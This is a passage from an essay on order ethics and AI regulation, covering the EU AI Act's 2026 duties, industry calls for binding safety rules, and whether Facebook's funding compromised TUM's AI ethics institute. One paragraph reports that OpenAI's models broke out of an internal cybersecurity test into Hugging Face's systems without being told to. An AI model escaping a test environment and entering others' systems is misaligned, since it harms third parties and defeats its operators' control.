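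More duties began on 2 August 2026. *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (Bergt 2026) reported that providers must make AI-generated content recognisable to people and machines, for instance with a watermark, and tell users when they are dealing with an AI. The EU put off other rules by about a year or more, most importantly the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the same period, argued that simplifying the rules should mean making them more precise, with clearer responsibilities, rather than deregulating.

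The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also date from 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

These are the real sanctions required under Lütge's theory, but the fines alone may not deter companies. If a company expects the Commission to catch half of all violations, even the maximum fine costs it only 1.5 percent of turnover on average, and releasing a powerful model before its rivals do may be worth more than that. Losing access to the European market would be a much stronger deterrent.

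*Wenn die KI-Konzerne nach Regeln rufen* ("When the AI companies call for rules"), a 2026 article in Think Ordo!, discusses two remaining gaps in the law. The publication works in the German tradition of *Ordnungspolitik*, but Lütge did not write the article. One gap concerns liability. If an AI agent orders the wrong parts for a factory, a court needs a record of the agent's instructions and permissions to tell whether the model or the factory was at fault. The AI Act requires such records only for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the obligations for those systems. The Commission also withdrew its planned directive on AI liability in 2025. Lütge's proposal to put a black box in every car would solve the same problem on the road.

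The other gap concerns research. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately loosened their safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to break out. Anselm Küsters of the Centrum für Europäische Politik, a think tank, believes the Act's reporting duties probably don't cover such a case, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market.

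### Can order ethics wait for the law?

Order ethics makes it hard to defend introducing guidelines before laws. A guideline without sanctions relies on voluntary restraint, which Lütge himself says competitors exploit. In the two-firm example, a firm that takes care alone gives up 1 a year until the law takes effect. The law then benefits both firms equally, so the careful firm gets nothing back for starting early. A company hoping to escape regulation would welcome an ethicist's recommendation to start with guidelines, which is one reason Facebook's funding of his institute drew criticism.

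The best reply is that a binding rule can require everyone to do the wrong thing. The AI Act's history supports this. The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained no duties for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The duties for high-risk systems ran into trouble because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Guidelines are easier to correct, and they can show legislators which demands engineers can meet, as Germany's 2017 driving guidelines did for the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

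But the driving rules had an advantage that most AI guidelines lack. Before the Act of 2021, no manufacturer could put driverless cars into regular service on German roads, so a careless firm could not use those four years to take the market from a careful one. Chatbot developers needed no such permission, and nothing else held them back. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and its rivals hurried to follow. Guidelines can safely prepare the way for law if something else restrains competitors in the meantime.

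By 2026, some developers were themselves asking for common limits. Grewe reported in *Self-improving AI and the risk of losing control* that Anthropic called in June for a coordinated pause in developing particularly powerful systems. According to Think Ordo!, OpenAI called in September for binding safety rules, including independent audits and shared criteria for when to slow down or stop. Think Ordo! explains these appeals much as Lütge would, by arguing that a developer is at a disadvantage if it alone is cautious. More voluntary guidelines would not remove that disadvantage.

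Safety rules can reduce danger and protect the market leaders at the same time, so the companies' appeals for rules do not show that those rules are good. Suppose a required test costs €50 million. That is 50 cents per customer for a company with 100 million customers, but €50 per customer for a newcomer with one million. Think Ordo! therefore asks whether every developer needs its own large safety department or equivalent checks by outside experts would be enough.

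Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that competition law should let AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. This resembles Lütge's preference for joint commitments by firms where no world legislature exists. As he would expect, companies in other countries could stay outside the agreement and gain ground. An agreement on pace also restrains the competition that Lütge considers good for society. Think Ordo! would allow such cooperation only for a narrow purpose, under independent supervision and on fair terms for other companies wanting to join. It would not let the market leaders decide whether a newcomer's precautions are good enough.

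Badly aimed rules are still a danger in 2026, but that is now a reason to draft carefully rather than to wait. Legislators can amend a bad rule, as they did when they postponed parts of the AI Act. They may have no such chance after an accident with a system that has escaped its operators' control. Lütge rejected the demand that self-driving cars be ready for every eventuality before anyone may use them, because delay leads to deaths. The same reasoning applies to holding back a law until legislators are sure it is right.

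## Was the Munich institute independent of Facebook, which paid for its launch?

In January 2019 Facebook promised the IEAI $7.5 million (€6.5 million) over five years. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, confirmed the gift at DLD, a technology conference in Munich, according to TUM's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. The written announcement came from Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. He ran applied machine learning at Facebook, and he used the word "independent" five times, by the count of Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence...*

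He also wrote that Facebook looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which would make them "more actionable and impactful". He mentioned that Facebook already worked with AI4People, whose scientific board Lütge had joined the year before, but did not explain what that work involved. His remark shows that Facebook and Lütge both had ties to AI4People, but not that Facebook had any say in its principles.

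Whether the institute was independent depends on what Facebook could influence. Facebook might have controlled the findings, steered the choice of topics, or only improved its own image. Most of the critics spoke up in the first months of 2019, before the institute had any projects to present, so they were judging the terms of the gift rather than the research.

### What everyone promised

Lütge told DWIH New York that Facebook's money was a gift for research and created no obligations towards the company. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), he said that "clear statements" on paper left the institute "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, and that he would not have taken part otherwise. A Facebook spokesperson told Williams that the institute would not have to report its choice of projects or its publications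 to the company. TUM's spokesperson added that researchers could ignore Facebook's advice.

Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government how TUM would protect the institute's independence. The science ministry replied, in Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019), that Facebook had set no conditions and could exert no influence. It also pointed to TUM's code of conduct for fundraising and to a planned international advisory board.

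Osgyan tried again in July and asked for the wording of the contract. In the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), the ministry repeated its assurances almost word for word, this time citing TUM for the claim that there were no conditions. It also admitted that it did not have the text of the contract.

The federal government had no information about the agreement with TUM, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019). Members of the Left Party had asked whether Facebook was a suitable partner after its data scandals, including the one in which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica gained access to data on up to 87 million users. The government replied that private money does not call the independence of research into question, and that universities decide for themselves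 whether to accept it.

These official answers therefore add almost no evidence beyond TUM's own statements. The Bavarian government passed on what the university had said, and the federal government stated a general principle without having seen the contract.

### What the contract reportedly said

TUM and Facebook kept the contract confidential, but by early 2020 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Der Tagesspiegel* had reported parts of it. Facebook could stop paying at any time after the first instalment. Lütge had to be the director unless Facebook gave TUM prior written approval to appoint someone else. Christian Kreiß, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences, wrote the *Tagesspiegel* article, in which the headline described the secret contract as "telling".

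If these reports are right, the ministry was wrong to say that Facebook had set no conditions. TUM's public statement that Facebook supported the institute "without further specifications" is also hard to reconcile with a clause naming the director. Lütge's own statement is more consistent with the reports, because he was talking about what the institute could research, which neither clause restricts.

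Donors can have an innocent reason for naming a director, since they often back a particular scholar whose plans they have read and don't want the university to give the money to somebody else. To protect against that, a donor needs only the right to withdraw if the scholar leaves. Approval of the successor goes further, because it gives the donor a say in who runs the institute after the person it chose has gone.

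Facebook's right to stop paying matters more from day to day. If it was paying in five instalments of €1.3 million, it could still have withheld €5.2 million after the first.

### Could Facebook control the findings?

Facebook was unlikely to censor the institute's papers directly. Neither of the reported clauses let it see papers before publication or block them. German professors also have a constitutional right to academic freedom, and a company that tried to suppress a paper would risk the researchers telling a newspaper.

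A donor can also influence research by making people afraid of losing the money. Lütge's answer was that the grant would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, not permanent professorships. He told Times Higher Education that this put the institute under less pressure to get the grant renewed, so it had less reason to avoid antagonising Facebook.

He was right about the university, which would not be left paying professors' salaries when the grant ran out. But temporary contracts may make the researchers more dependent on the donor. Unlike a tenured professor, who can annoy a donor and keep their job, a postdoc whose contract ends next year has a personal interest in the next instalment.

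Williams recalled that in 2017 a Washington think tank funded by Google parted with a senior researcher's whole team after the researcher posted praise for the EU's decision to fine Google. The post had allegedly angered Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The case shows that a donor's displeasure can matter even when the donor has no contractual right over findings. Acting on that displeasure can also harm the donor, since the story was still damaging Google two years later.

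Facebook had funded the Munich institute partly to gain a reputation for taking ethics seriously, and it would have lost that reputation by withdrawing after a critical study. This gave the institute some protection, because it made a public break unlikely. A quieter response, such as not renewing the grant after five years, would have harmed Facebook's reputation much less.

Lütge tells companies not to rely on a manager's good character when incentives work against it, yet the main safeguard he offered for his own institute's independence was his word that he would not have accepted a gift with conditions attached. TUM could have removed most of the pressure by asking for the whole sum at the start. It could also have published the contract so that outsiders could check the assurances.

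### Who chose the topics?

Facebook's influence on research topics is a more realistic concern, because the company had openly asked to be heard on research proposals. Williams thought that even benign influence of this kind might threaten the institute's independence.

The formal procedure gives Facebook no vote. According to IEAI's *Governance*, a committee of three professors decides on research projects. The members listed are Lütge himself, the sociologist of science Sabine Maasen and the political scientist Eugenia Conceição-Heldt. An international advisory board evaluates the institute's work and recommends future directions. TUM's president gave that board a larger role when he convened it in 2019. According to IEAI's *TUM convenes advisory board of the Institute for Ethics in AI*, it would be "centrally involved" in selecting projects and would apply strict rules in ranking the applications.

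As Lütge had promised, none of the board's six members worked for Facebook. They included a human rights specialist from the Helsinki Foundation in Warsaw, a sociologist from Mainz and the president of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering. They also included the chief executive of Intel Germany, whose company sells chips for AI, and Anton Losinger, the auxiliary bishop who had served with Lütge on the Ethics Commission for automated driving. The board could reject a proposal written to please Facebook, but it was less obviously suited to noticing if nobody had proposed a study Facebook would dislike.

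One of the institute's own rules may have influenced its research topics more than Facebook did. Every project had to pair engineering with social science, and at least one of the two applicants had to work at TUM. The rule makes sense for an institute that wants its ethics research used in working software, as happened with the Munich driving program. But it favours questions about how to build a system better over questions about whether a company should build it. An engineer and a sociologist are more likely to apply together for money to design a fairer way of choosing which advertisements people see than to study whether Facebook should be allowed to track people in order to sell advertising.

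That was the subject Julia Powles, an expert on technology law at the University of Western Australia, most wanted academics to examine. She told Williams that some of the hardest ethical problems in AI lay "directly with Facebook", whose business was to target people by watching every part of their daily lives. She called the company's funding of research that helped insulate this business a "smart strategy", and asked whether it was ethical.

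Lütge did not rule such subjects out. In Quiñonero Candela's announcement, Lütge listed among the institute's core questions what happens when people "leave data traces on the internet" or get their information through algorithms, which fairly describes using Facebook. The projects mentioned so far in connection with his institute, on self-driving cars and the pandemic, have little to do with that. But Lütge had worked on cars for years before he met Sandberg in Munich, and the pandemic was unexpected, so these projects are weak evidence that the institute avoided studying its donor.

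A list of all the proposals the institute received, including those it rejected, would be better evidence. If the committee had repeatedly rejected proposals to study Facebook's news feed or advertising, that would count heavily against the institute. If nobody had submitted such proposals, the tandem rule might be the reason, or researchers might have assumed that an institute funded by Facebook would not want them. The strongest evidence in the institute's favour would be studies of Facebook's products with findings the company disliked.

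In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argue that such funding can improve a company's public image, influence which questions scientists ask and help the company find academics who are receptive to its views. This last effect fits the clause about the director better than censorship does. Lütge had defended competition and self-interest for well over a decade before Facebook gave him anything, and he preferred to begin with guidelines rather than laws. Facebook could choose him for views he already held, and the contract reportedly ensured that he stayed.

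That doesn't make his views wrong or insincere. But when a company funds one existing school of thought, it gets that school more attention than its rivals, even if every scholar in it is honest. A second donor with different interests would have helped, and both Lütge and Facebook said in 2019 that the institute would look for other backers. The original five-year grant ended around the beginning of 2024. The institute's governance page lists no funders, so it doesn't show whether Meta still pays.

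### What did Facebook get out of it?

Lütge more or less conceded that the gift helped Facebook's image, so this is the least disputed part of the story. In *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* (2019), Chris Köver of netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights, called the gift a successful marketing measure. Outlets from the television news to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had reported Facebook's commitment to ethics as soon as Sandberg announced it, and Köver thought this was cheap publicity. The $1.5 million a year was indeed little for Facebook, which took in about $56 billion in 2018, or $1.5 million roughly every quarter of an hour. Kreiß accused TUM of turning itself into an extension of Facebook's marketing department.

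Others were more guarded. Alexander Filipović, a media ethicist in Munich, was concerned but said he trusted the university. Virginia Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, told Times Higher Education that universities had to be "very aware" of ethics washing, but that she did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, thought industry could legitimately fund ethics research, as long as nobody treated the funding as "a kind of 'absolution'". Dignum and Chatila had co-written the AI4People framework with Lütge the year before.

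Lütge called the arrangement a win-win situation. He told Times Higher Education that if Facebook's reputation improved while the institute made algorithms fairer and safer for many people, "this is OK". This reasoning applies order ethics to donors. But he said Facebook could not just provide the money without acting on the institute's findings. Neither of the reported clauses requires Facebook to act on them.

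The argument works if the donor's gain harms nobody. The good press a pharmaceutical company gets for funding a malaria clinic makes no one worse off. But Facebook's reputation affects how strictly politicians regulate it. If the gift persuaded even a few legislators that the company could be left to sort out its own ethics, part of the benefit came at the expense of people whom a law would have protected and who had not agreed to the deal. Lütge acknowledged that companies sometimes fund academic advice to avoid regulation, but replied that Facebook had made clear it was happy to accept government oversight. By the standards of his own theory that is weak evidence, because a company can welcome oversight in general and still fight each rule that would cost it money.

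### Metzinger's washing machines

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, of the University of Mainz, made the charge of delay most forcefully. He was one of the 52 members of the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose requirements Lütge later turned into advice for the car industry. When the group's guidelines came out in April 2019, Metzinger attacked them in a *Tagesspiegel* article with "ethics washing machines" in its German title; the English version is *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. In the longer extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also complained that the industry was using ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for a large-scale investment strategy.

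That article was about Brussels, but Metzinger criticised TUM later in the month at a conference of European universities in Paris. He said that TUM had done "great damage to its reputation" and that nobody believed Facebook was sincere, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). Lütge replied in the same article that Facebook had understood it needed to change, and that even if one questions a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome". Facebook declined to comment.

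Ben Wagner had made this kind of accusation before Metzinger, in the title of a chapter, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Its subtitle adds the related charge of "ethics-shopping", or picking whichever principles restrict you least. Metzinger, however, had watched it happen. In *No red lines* (2019), which Köver wrote with Alexander Fanta, he describes how he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were asked to list things Europe should never do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Industry representatives then pushed the group to delete the term "red lines" and the word "non-negotiable" from the text. Counting lobbyists, industry had 26 of the 52 seats, while the group had only four experts in ethics. Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final guidelines,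 shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

Köver and Fanta put the Munich institute in the same category, but the evidence for the two cases is very different. In Brussels, Metzinger could name the words that were removed and who wanted them removed. His objections to the Munich institute concerned Facebook's motives and TUM's reputation, and he did not identify anything Facebook had changed there.

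Even the Brussels case is hard to interpret. The EU's ban on social scoring took effect only in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines came out. A critic can argue that the industry used the guidelines to delay a ban by six years, while a defender can argue that they kept the subject under discussion until legislators were ready, and that a law as large as the AI Act would have taken years anyway. One institute in Munich can have made only a small difference either way, and nobody can say how fast Europe would have legislated without it.

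Metzinger wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics, and he wanted universities to take the debate away from companies. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine on higher education, he called the basic European idea exactly right and described how trustworthy AI could become a selling point against American and Chinese products. Lütge recommends much the same strategy to firms that want to profit from good conduct, but he and Metzinger disagreed about who should pay the ethicists.

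Magnus Rattray, who directed the University of Manchester's Data Science Institute, said at the Paris conference that it would be much better if technology companies paid tax and governments then funded centres like the one in Munich. A company would get no publicity from its taxes, and it could not stop paying them after a critical study.

Rattray was then asked about the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, with which he was involved and which also takes corporate money. He replied that companies hold so much data that such an institute can hardly do without them, and that their money was "ringfenced" for their own projects. By contrast, Lütge could spend Facebook's gift to TUM on whatever he liked. This protected his choice of research, but the gift supported the institute as a whole, so all of its projects would have been threatened if Facebook had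 stopped paying.
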